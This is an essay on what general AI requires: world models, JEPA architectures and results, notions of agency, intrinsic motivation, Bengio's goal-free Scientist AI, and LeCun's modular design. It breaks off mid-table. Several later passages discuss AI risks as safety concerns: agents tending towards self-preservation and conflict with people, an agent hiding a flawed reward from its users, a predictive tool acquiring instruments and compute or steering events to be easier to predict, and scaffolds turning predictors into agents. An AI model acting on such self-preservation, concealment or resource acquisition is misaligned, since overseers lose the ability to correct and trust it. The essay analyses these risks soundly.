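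The robot at the door could manage with a list that reads "blue" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "red" for everything higher. This list implies a probability of about 0.3, but the robot can't run it to predict anything, and it is useless for a new kind of goal. A similar table could cover a whole environment. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, and goals of depth 101 allow 51 values of k for each. About 100,000 one-bit entries would cover every choice used in the proof, and another 400 entries would tell the agent how to get from any state to any other. The whole table would take up about 13 kilobytes, and an agent that used it would contain a world model by the theorem's definition.

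As Cifuentes points out, a table can't cover all goals of a given depth, because their number grows doubly exponentially with the depth. An agent that can handle any of them has to work out its answers from something more compact, most obviously estimates of the transition probabilities. This is a good reason to expect a general agent to have something closer to a usable model, but the argument depends on storage being limited and isn't part of the proof.

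Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that their result favours architectures with an explicit model. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" normally means that the agent trains without a separate predictor, and the theorem does not rule that out. If such training produces a sufficiently general agent, the agent will have learned an implicit model. Richens and colleagues cite experiments that found implicit world models, and even signs of planning, in networks trained without an explicit one. A designer could equally conclude from the theorem that the explicit model can be left out.

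In environments that fit its assumptions, the theorem rules out general competence without knowledge of how the world works, and no training method avoids the difficulty of acquiring it. A world model is therefore a functional requirement for an agent that must commit to long plans in advance. The case for making it a separate component rests on other advantages that Richens and colleagues mention, such as learning from less experience and letting people inspect what the system expects. Designs with explicit predictors, such as Dreamer and JEPA, have to demonstrate these gains in efficiency and convenience in practice.

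## Building a world model: what to predict and how to test it

If an explicit world model is worth building only for efficiency, its designer must decide what it should predict. The model can predict raw observations, such as the next video frame, or a learned summary of them. The designer can also leave out the separate predictor and rely on what a language model or policy learns about the world anyway.

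### What the model should predict

Suppose a robot has to push a cup across a table, and its camera can also see a tree moving in the wind. A model that predicts raw video has to predict the leaves as well as the cup. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) sets out the usual objection that this wastes capacity on irrelevant details. But raw prediction has advantages too. The camera supplies the target, so the network can't change it to make its task easier. People can watch the predictions, and the target keeps details that may matter for a later task.

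A model that predicts representations starts by turning each image into a list of numbers, which can leave out details such as individual leaves. Prediction then takes much less compute, so a planner can compare many more actions in the same time. But the representation may also leave out something a later task needs. To inspect the predictions, people have to train another network to turn them back into images.

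An implicit model needs no extra component. Zhu points out that text is full of actions and their consequences, so a language model can learn what tends to follow what by predicting the next token. This includes events that no robot has recorded, such as surgery or bankruptcy. But as Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, an implicit model has no separate function that predicts the next state. A planner can query a language model about what would happen, but nothing guarantees that the answer matches the knowledge the model uses when it acts. Oh's main argument for an explicit model is that a designer can change the goal and keep the same predictor.

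These choices can be combined. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *LLM-JEPA*, for example, bring training on representations to language models.

### How a JEPA learns

A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is LeCun's proposal for predicting representations. For a robot, one training step works like this:

1. An encoder turns the current image o_t into a representation z_t.
2. A second encoder turns the next image into z_(t+1). It is usually the same network as the first, or a slowly updated copy of it.
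3. A predictor f receives z_t and the robot's action a_t, and outputs a guess, ẑ_(t+1) = f(z_t, a_t).
4. The loss is the squared distance ‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖², and training changes the predictor and the encoder to reduce it.

Versions for still images do the same with the visible and hidden parts of one picture, without an action. In either case, training needs no rewards or labels.

The goal comes in only when the robot plans. Someone supplies an image of the desired result, which the encoder turns into z_g. The planner then searches for the H actions that minimise

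Σ α_k · ‖ẑ_(t+k) − z_g‖²

where k runs from 1 to H and the weights α_k set how much each future step counts. The robot carries out only the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control.

### Why the representation can collapse

The encoder and predictor can reach zero training error without learning anything about the images, for example by both outputting (0, 0) every time. This is called representation collapse. It can also be partial, as when two numbers in the representation are always equal, which makes one of them redundant.

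One remedy is to treat the target z_(t+1) as fixed during each update (a "stop-gradient"), so that training can't reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. Training can still reach the constant solution, but it usually doesn't. DINO-WM, a world model from 2024, uses an encoder that was trained beforehand and then kept fixed. This prevents collapse, but it also means the encoder can't learn which details matter for the robot. A third method, VICReg, penalizes representations in which a number varies too little or two numbers are correlated.

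LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, replaces these devices with a single penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, with the same spread in every direction. Checking a distribution's shape in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the representations onto many random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. If the encoder gives every input the same representation, every projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. If two numbers in the representation are always equal, the projection onto their difference is a spike at zero, so random directions close to that one also reveal this partial collapse. One weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty relative to the prediction loss.

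Collapse can still happen in practice. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report that 3 of 36 runs with the default λ collapsed abruptly, as did runs with every other value they tried. Limiting the size of each update prevented most but not all of these failures.

A representation can also avoid collapse without capturing the right things. One theorem gives conditions under which LeJEPA recovers the world's true variables, up to a rotation. Yang, in *Close Read*, judges this direction of the theorem correct, but that direction assumes the variables follow a Gaussian distribution, which rules out variables such as whether a door is open or closed.

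### Planning with a JEPA

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is the best-known test on real robots. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. For a box, the figures were 65% and 10%.

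The same researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place tasks, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and considered ten times as many candidates. This supports the claim that predicting representations takes less computation than generating video, although the two models differ in much more than what they predict. The robot needed help with longer tasks. People supplied images of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so the planner didn't have to work out the sequence itself.

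LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues, 2026) is a small system of this kind, with about 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, using only the prediction loss and SIGReg. On simulated control tasks it was competitive with DINO-WM and planned up to 48 times faster, largely because it represents an image as one vector instead of a couple of hundred.

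Compressing an image that far can reduce accuracy. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of another JEPA on a simulated block-pushing task. With a planner that samples candidate actions, the version with one vector per image succeeded in 74% of trials and took 0.24 seconds per plan, while the version with 196 vectors per image succeeded in 89% and took 5.4 seconds.

AdaJEPA is a world model that keeps learning while it plans. After each short burst of actions, it compares the representation it predicted with the one that followed. It then uses the five most recent observations to make one small correction to a few of its layers, and plans again. The baseline is the same model without corrections.

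| Simulated test | Frozen model | Adapting model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a familiar shape, after training on only 1,000 recordings | 28.1% | 60.8% |
| Familiar maze with normal physics | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| New maze layouts, correcting the last layers | 53.3% | 66.0% |
| New maze layouts, correcting the predictor's first layer and the encoder's last | 53.3% | 78.7% |

In the first test, the adapting model beat a frozen model that had trained on 16 times as many recordings and reached 43.5%. In a separate timing test, the corrections added at most 0.03 seconds per plan. However, the best choice of layers depended on the environment, and a designer may not know in advance what will change.

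Adaptation also can't supply features that the encoder never learned. When Wang and colleagues changed the pushed block from grey to red, adaptation brought only modest gains, probably because the model used colour to tell the block from the target marker. A decoder trained to turn the model's predictions back into images sometimes drew the red block as grey, and an unfamiliar shape as a similar familiar one. AdaJEPA returns to its original weights at the start of every episode, so it doesn't accumulate what it learns and doesn't yet provide continual learning. Its changing weights resemble the fast weights in Titans in this respect.

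### Training a policy inside the predictions

Searching for a plan at every step is slow. An alternative is to train a policy inside the world model, so that the agent can later act without searching. In the basic loop Oh describes, the model encodes a real observation, the policy chooses an action, the model samples a possible next state, and the policy chooses again from there.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) does this for Minecraft, having learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. One network compresses each frame into a representation from which it can reconstruct the picture, and a second predicts the next representation from the earlier ones and the player's actions. This is a compromise between the two kinds of prediction, because the second network works on compressed data while training the first to reconstruct the picture prevents collapse.

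Dreamer 4 next learns to imitate the players and to predict the reward for each task, such as mining iron. The final stage freezes the predictor and improves the policy by reinforcement learning, using predicted outcomes and rewards instead of real ones. A penalty keeps the policy close to human play, because the predictions are unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game during training. Obtaining a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent succeeded in 0.7% of hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent used about 100 times as much data. A policy that used the same network as Dreamer 4 but only imitated human players did worse. This comparison is the most useful one for a designer because it isolates the benefit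 of practising inside the model. The 0.7% success rate shows that the method can work on a very long task, but not that it is reliable.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates environments in which an agent could practice. From a text description, it produces an explorable scene at 24 frames per second, computing each frame from the earlier ones and the user's movements. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. If a user turns away from a wall and back within about a minute, the wall should look the same. Genie 3 generates observations, so anyone training an agent in its worlds still has to supply the agent and its goals. Such worlds could offer far more variety than recordings of one game if things in them behave as they would in reality.

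### The model that beat one 660 times larger

The 2026 study by Balestriero and LeCun, posted on 29 October, attracted attention for a different result. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, a small model with good training data represented the world better than a language model 660 times larger. This result seemed to support LeCun's view, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI.

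The study's measurement is much narrower. The main test uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten others that a vision model, DINOv2, represents most similarly. For its caption, they find the ten other captions that a text model represents most similarly. The score is the average fraction of items the two lists share, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

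| Text model | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on pairs of descriptions of the same picture | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA trained on two altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

About 1.8 of the ten neighbours matched for the small JEPA, and about 1.5 for Qwen. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the difference to the training pairs. Two descriptions of one picture share the scene but not the wording, so the JEPA learns to ignore wording. The beginning and end of a document share both a subject and an author's style, so a language model benefits from representing both.

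They support this with a theorem about two JEPAs trained separately, one on images and one on text. If their training pairs connect the same states of the world, the two models learn the same representation up to a rotation, because their training problems differ only in whether the states appear as images or text. The theorem assumes perfect training, a finite world that every observation fully reveals, and a solution that is unique up to rotation. None of the experiments meets these conditions exactly.

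The first three rows of the table use the same texts and encoder size, so they are good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, although only the winning method had its settings tuned. The comparison with Qwen is weaker because an image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each picture, so information from images had already entered the training text. In a smaller experiment, when Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with a paraphrase made from text alone, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The headline score also leaves out a fourth run, with a stronger SIGReg penalty, that scored 0.121. Including it lowers the average to 0.168, which is still above Qwen's score.

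The winning model doesn't predict what follows an action, so it isn't a world model in that sense. Balestriero and LeCun say their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, the kind robots use for planning. The text encoder also can't answer questions or write a program, as Qwen can.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested whether a high overlap is nonetheless a sign of general ability in 21 language models. When overlap was measured on pictures with detailed captions, models with more overlap also did better on two tests of general knowledge and science (correlations of 0.66 and 0.73), but overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on grade-school maths problems. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the measure isn't a universal proxy for capability.

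The measure is also coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap for one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the number of candidates increased from 1,024 to 15 million. With few candidates, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles in both lists. With millions, the vision model finds cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions that name the same make, so the lists no longer match even though both make sense. The small JEPA kept its lead on a set of 5,000 pictures, which is still far smaller than 15 million.

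Neither paper replies directly to the October study, since Koepke and colleagues wrote theirs in April and Herbst and colleagues don't cite it. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, calls the broader hypothesis that models of different kinds converge on one representation somewhat controversial. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, is far more confident, but the new evidence he cites is that language models resemble one another, which is weak evidence about whether they resemble vision models. The October study helps show how to train text representations that resemble visual ones, but it has almost no bearing on which architecture could reach general intelligence.

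### Tests that make a world model look better than it is

Realistic video is poor evidence of correct physics. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from early 2025, tested eight video generators by giving them the start of a filmed experiment and comparing their continuations with what really happened. A score of 100 meant matching the film as closely as a second take of the same experiment would. The best generator scored about 30. OpenAI's Sora made the clips that were hardest to tell from real ones, but it had the lowest physics score, 10. Newer generators may do better.

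Accuracy one step ahead can also mislead, because errors accumulate when a model predicts from its own predictions. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 7 times as large after 20 steps and 117 times as large after 50. JEPA-Anything, from PhAI Labs, is a JEPA variant that divides its prediction among several branches. According to Huxiu's *PhAI Labs联合多校发布JEPA-Anything跨领域预测框架，肿瘤与行星轨道共享同一预测核心* (2026), its error on a fluid-flow equation was 39.7% lower than a standard JEPA's, but its lead shrank markedly when the number of prediction steps rose from 20 to 50. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for actions with good predicted results, and some of those predictions look good only because they are wrong. Replanning every few steps limits the damage. AdaJEPA, for example, plans 25 actions ahead but carries out only five before observing again and replanning.

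A model can give correct answers without having a coherent map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models almost always proposed legal turns and usually reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others in impossible ways. When the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns, the share of trips completed by a model trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Detours had much less effect on a model of the same kind trained on random routes, so the failures were due at least partly to the training data rather than the architecture.

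Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025 with a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and that law changed from one set of solar systems to another.

JEPA-Anything's developers recovered Kepler's third law from its internal signals, but this is limited evidence that the model does better. Under the law, a planet's orbital frequency varies with the size of its orbit to the power −1.5, and they measured −1.4991. Any model that follows the planets accurately has to reproduce their frequencies, and plotting those frequencies against the sizes of the orbits then reveals the law. It would be more informative to change the mass of the star, or add a planet, and see whether the predictions still hold.

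## Deciding where goals and actions come from

A world model can predict the result of each action, but something else has to supply a goal and choose the action. When V-JEPA 2 moved a cup, a person supplied the goal as an image and a planner searched for the actions. Whether a general intelligence must do more of this itself depends partly on the meaning of "agency", which people use for at least four different abilities.

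### Four meanings of agency

Suppose a company uses an AI system to buy supplies for its warehouse.

| Meaning of agency | What the system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on instructions | Places the order that a manager specifies | Every task |
| Pursuing a goal over many steps | Keeps the warehouse stocked for three months and changes its plan when a supplier goes bankrupt | The goal |
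| Choosing what to learn from | Places a small order with an unfamiliar supplier to find out how reliable it is | Usually the goal |
| Forming its own goals | Decides, unasked, that the company should produce less waste, and works towards that | Whether to allow it |

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may suggest informative experiments to a scientist but pursue nothing beyond the current question. Another system may work on an assigned goal for months without ever setting a goal of its own.

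Proposals for AGI differ on which decisions about goals and actions the system must make itself. Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to pursue goals, but the environment supplies the reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls for agents that explore and pursue long-term goals, though users can set the goals. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) puts more weight on a system's ability to choose what to learn from. Oh lists autonomous goal formation among the unsolved problems critical for AGI. In Sutton's OaK, the system sets its own subtasks, while LeCun's modular design builds basic drives into a cost module.

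Some definitions are even stricter. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties agency to living things, which have to keep rebuilding the structures that keep them alive, and treats creating new norms as a further step. Bakshi borrows a legal distinction between participants in a system of rules, who can have obligations, and the instruments they use. These may be good accounts of organisms and legal persons, but a machine could meet neither definition and still learn any job a person can do.

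### Why people disagree about the same system

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency can only be judged relative to a frame of reference. They start from a standard definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

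The problem is clearest for the goal condition. A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping a room at 20°C, but a broken one that always sends the same signal could count as having the goal of sending that signal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone can't rule these goals out. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal.

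The same difficulty arises with a language model that repairs software. An observer can describe the network alone as a fixed function that turns text into more text, or include the scaffold and describe a system that keeps notes, reacts to error messages and continues until the program works. Both descriptions are accurate, but the goal is inside the system only if the observer draws the boundary to include the prompt that states it.

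Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. If someone opens a window, the working thermostat turns up the heating and the broken one does nothing, so attributing a "goal" helps predict only the working one. Abel and colleagues mention this kind of usefulness, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as one possible way to select a frame. They leave open whether intelligence requires agency. A designer can avoid much of the dispute by specifying the system's boundary and which of the four abilities the system needs.

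### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton expect the next large advances to come from agents that learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens. They give such agents four features:

- They live in a continuing stream of experience, which may last for years, instead of short conversations.
- They act on the world and observe it directly, for example by running code or operating a telescope, as well as by exchanging text with people.
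- Their rewards measure real consequences.
- They plan by predicting those consequences, and may reason in ways that people don't.

A health assistant of this kind would follow a user's sleep, heart rate and activity for months. Before recommending a gym, it would use a world model to predict how the recommendation might change these measurements. Its reward would combine the measurements according to the user's goal, such as getting fitter, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct that combination.

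The main argument is that rewards based on people's judgements limit a system in a way that rewards based on measured results don't. Developers often train language models on raters' judgements of an answer, made before anyone has acted on it. If unusual advice would work better than the raters expect, training still discourages it, so the system can't go far beyond what they already believe.

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, is Silver and Sutton's main example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can use experience to go beyond its human examples, but not that it can do without them.

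Silver and Sutton's argument also concerns superhuman ability, whereas AGI as usually defined only has to match people's range of abilities. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many of these abilities to a competent level. To make experience a requirement for AGI, they would need to show that imitation leaves out something ordinary people can do. The most plausible candidate is learning on the job, as when a new employee gets better by dealing with customers and software that no training text describes.

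Language models trained by reinforcement learning already have some of the four features. A coding agent acts on real files, and its reward in training can come from running the program. It usually lacks the continuing stream, since its weights stop changing when training ends. But Silver and Sutton define adaptation to include learning from feedback in the context window, so even this feature doesn't require changing weights. They also believe that today's technology is a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms. Their proposal is therefore mostly about where training data and rewards come from, and only partly about architecture.

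It is less clear how well the method works when results are slow or hard to measure. A program can be tested thousands of times a day, but a five-year business plan produces one result in five years, and that result depends partly on luck. Dupoux and colleagues note that learning from action usually needs a great many attempts and a well-specified reward, which everyday settings rarely provide.

### Whether watching is enough

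A different argument for agency is that passive data can't separate causes from correlations. Suppose half the people in a town go to a gym. They sleep well on 80% of nights, and everyone else on 50%, so the average is 65%. Exercise may improve sleep, or it may have no effect, and regular working hours may both improve sleep and make it easier to get to the gym. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. But if everyone joined a gym, the average would rise to 80% under the first explanation and stay at 65% under the second.

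To learn about causes, an AI system needs the results of interventions, such as choosing at random who gets a gym membership, but it doesn't have to intervene itself. A language model can get these results from its training text, which describes many experiments and what people concluded from them. It can't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has done, though a person could carry out the experiment and report back.

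Reinforcement learning lets language models make some interventions of their own. When a coding agent changes one line and reruns a failing test, it learns what that line does. Models get far less such practice in medicine or politics, where a mistaken intervention can hurt people.

Sutton also argued, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that predicting the next word isn't a real goal for a language model because it doesn't change the world. This is correct during pretraining, when the text already exists and the model's guess has no effect on which word comes next. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as Sutton holds, a pure predictor isn't intelligent.

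The objection is much weaker against a model that has also had reinforcement learning. The model's output changes files, the changes affect what it sees next, and training has favoured whatever led to success many steps later. The length of the tasks that such agents can complete has also grown quickly. An employee who completes an assignment is pursuing a goal even though someone else set it, and a model can likewise pursue a goal that came from the developers who wrote the reward or the user who wrote the prompt. The goal's origin shows only that these models don't form their own goals, which Silver and Sutton don't require.

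### Intrinsic motivation

An agent that chooses what to learn from needs some way to prefer one experience over another. Intrinsic motivation means that the agent generates a reward for itself, alongside any reward from outside. Dupoux and colleagues mention three sources of it:

- Novelty rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. A common bonus for reaching state s is β/√N(s), where N(s) counts the visits so far and β sets the strength.
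- Curiosity rewards it for reaching situations that its world model predicted badly, since it has something to learn there.
- Empowerment rewards it for reaching situations in which its actions have a large influence on what happens next.

Curiosity helps most when outside rewards are rare. For example, an agent might face 20 rooms in a row, each with two doors. One door leads to the next room and the other back to the start, and the only reward is in the last room. An agent that picks doors at random has to get 19 choices right in a row, which is about one chance in 500,000 on each attempt, so it will probably learn nothing for a very long time. With a novelty bonus, it gets a reward for every new room and can learn the doors one at a time. Curiosity can also mislead an agent. A screen showing random static stays unpredictable forever, so an agent that seeks prediction errors may just keep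 watching it.

Nobody has shown that intrinsic motivation is necessary. Human examples can replace much exploration, as they did for Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that knowledge from human data has reduced the need to explore, although they think it also limits what agents discover.

An ordinary goal can also give an agent a reason to explore. Suppose the warehouse system has 100 orders to place, and its usual supplier charges $100 for each. An unfamiliar supplier charges either $80 or $120, with equal probability. One trial order costs the usual $100 on average. But if the price is $80, the system saves $20 on each of the other 99 orders, so the trial is worth $990 on average. A system designed only to minimize cost would try the new supplier if it could do this calculation. In most real settings the calculation is too hard, and a novelty or curiosity bonus is a simpler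 substitute.

Children seem to have built-in drives of this kind. Dupoux and colleagues point out that infants' early sounds don't resemble the speech around them and appear even in children with hearing loss. But this evidence comes from only one species, which had to learn without a recorded collection of other people's experience.

The evidence that a system must form its own goals is weaker still. Any long task requires intermediate goals, such as finding a new supplier, but they serve a purpose that somebody else can set. The "reward is enough" hypothesis, which Silver and Sutton cite, holds that maximising even a single simple reward in a rich environment may produce broad intelligence, because success would demand so many skills. If that is right, a fixed goal from outside is sufficient and self-chosen goals are unnecessary. (The hypothesis doesn't imply that a reward is necessary.)

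### A general intelligence without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case against agency and proposes the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to agents. It defines agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (ways to affect the world) and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would keep only the intelligence.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Because many theories may fit the same data, the answer takes account of all of them:

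P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose a factory's batteries overheat, and after looking at the data the world model gives a 75% probability to faulty cells and 25% to a faulty charger. Someone asks whether a new charger would solve the problem. If the cells are at fault, the chance is 10%, and if the charger is, it is 90%. The answer is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. The system reports 30% and stops. It has no preference about what the factory does, and people decide whether to replace the charger.

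Silver and Sutton also want a world model that predicts the effects of actions. They would add a goal and a planner to it, which Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave out. LawZero, a nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, says its principle is to separate understanding, however deep, from preferences about how the world should turn out.

Even a predictor could acquire something like a goal by accident. If it announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A predictor that is rewarded for such successes learns to make forecasts that influence events. A designer can remove much of this incentive by training the predictor only on events that its answers can't affect. Bengio and colleagues include safeguards against unexpected agency in their plan.

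Most of the published progress is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced that Bengio's team had developed a mathematical framework for a predictor that answers honestly and pursues no goals of its own. Later the same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and test the system's core components at scale. Until those tests produce results, nobody can say how a Scientist AI would compare with an agent of similar size.

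Bengio and colleagues want to leave out goals for safety. They argue that agents tend towards self-preservation, which can bring a powerful agent into conflict with people. Even if they are right, this shows only that general intelligence without goals would be valuable, not that it is possible. Silver and Sutton argue that the opposite design, an agent that learns from experience, has safety benefits of its own. Such an agent could notice that people are unhappy with its behaviour, and its users could correct a bad reward before it does much damage. They admit that these agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene. Correcting the reward works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent hasn't learned to hide it.

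### Why a useful tool may become an agent

Critics of goal-free designs argue that a tool works better when it can make more choices for itself, and that each added choice makes it more like an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a well-known version of this argument in 2016.

Some of these choices concern the tool's own computations and need no goal beyond a correct answer. A Scientist AI can't consider every possible theory, so it has to learn which ones are worth considering. Language models similarly learn through reinforcement learning which lines of reasoning to follow.

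Choosing data can save far more effort. Suppose a chemical reaction starts above an unknown temperature, and there are 1,024 possible settings. If the tool picks each experiment, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time and find the threshold in 10 experiments. If the temperatures are chosen at random, 10 experiments leave about 170 settings in doubt on average.

Selecting the next experiment is still a modest kind of agency, and a person can approve each one. The danger grows if training rewards the tool for its accuracy over months. The tool could then increase its reward by acquiring more instruments and computing power, or by making the world easier to predict. A designer can avoid much of this by scoring each experiment only on the information it is likely to provide, but the tool would then be worse at long investigations whose early steps become useful only later. Human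 approval is also too slow for some tasks, such as a robot catching a falling cup.

The argument gives a convincing reason to expect that companies will prefer agents, because agents will often be faster and cheaper. It would show that AGI requires agency only if some tasks were impossible for people acting on a good predictor's answers. The best candidates are tasks that leave no time for human decisions. Whether they show that AGI requires agency depends on whether AGI has to do the work itself or may advise someone who does it.

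### Agency supplied by the scaffold

A scaffold can also supply the goal for a model that has none. Even a Scientist AI could become part of an agent if a program repeatedly queried it for the action most likely to reach some goal and then took that action. The absence of goals is therefore a property of the predictor, and the people who deploy it have to keep the whole system free of goals.

The scaffold can make a large difference to performance. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same network, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. What looks like weak agency in a model can therefore partly be a memory problem outside it. But the scaffold only kept the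 reasoning available, and the model still had to decide what to explore and what the results meant.

### General ability spread over many agents

General ability might also belong to a group rather than a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" AGI made up of agents with complementary skills, each too limited to count as AGI. They might work together like the staff of a company, or trade in a market where prices combine information that no single participant has. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes them as saying that the group's intelligence will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold".

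*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, goes further and calls the idea of a single dominant mind "almost certainly wrong". It argues that earlier jumps in intelligence, such as those that followed language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation. It also cites experiments on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose chains of thought contain debates between different points of view. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made such debates more common, and encouraging them improved accuracy on hard problems.

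These experiments support the value of disagreement in reasoning, but not the need for many agents, because one network produced all the points of view. The historical examples show that groups can achieve more than individuals, which is compatible with each member already being generally intelligent. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), also written for the DeepMind Institute, treats better coordination as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and AI that improves itself.

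Adding agents can make a system more or less reliable. If five agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If a job passes through five specialist agents that each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and nothing checks their work, the job succeeds only 77% of the time.

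In *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, Ko and Jin (2026) illustrate other failures with an imagined network of intelligent household objects that might notice a teenager's depression. Even if each object is competent on its own, false alarms could destroy the family's trust, the objects could wait for one another and never act, or an attacker could corrupt their shared judgement.

A group must also meet the same functional requirements as a single system. It must keep track of a changing situation and remember what matters, though shared files may hold the memory and a coordinating program may assign the work. The hardest test is a task that none of its members can do. A fixed team of specialists would fail it, however well they coordinate. To be generally intelligent in Chollet's sense, the group would have to train a new specialist or include at least one member that can learn the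 task.

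## Joining the parts: LeCun's modular design and a controller for learning

The JEPA systems that planned robot movements are attempts to build a world model, which is one of six modules in the complete agent that LeCun (2022) describes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He says that almost all of the ideas in the design are older and that his contribution is a way to fit them together.

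### Six modules in a cycle

Suppose a household robot has to carry a glass of water across a kitchen. One cycle goes like this:

1. The perception module turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. The cost module gives every predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and adds the numbers up.
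5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, repeating steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and begins again.

Short-term memory stores the states and their costs along the way. The configurator prepares the other five modules for the task at hand.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) = Σ u_i · IC_i(s) + Σ v_j · TC_j(s)

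IC is the intrinsic cost, a fixed set of basic drives that the designer specifies. For a robot, they might include avoiding collisions and keeping the battery charged. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. To train it, the system takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the old state. A robot whose battery once ran flat far from a charger could learn to predict a high cost when its battery is half empty in a distant room. The configurator sets the weights u_i and v_j and can also focus the critic on the current task.

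### Scoring three plans

A wet patch in the kitchen lies on the direct route. The actor considers three plans of three steps each. The intrinsic cost covers energy use and the danger of falling, and the critic scores how much of the errand remains.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost of the three predicted states | Critic's cost for the same states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
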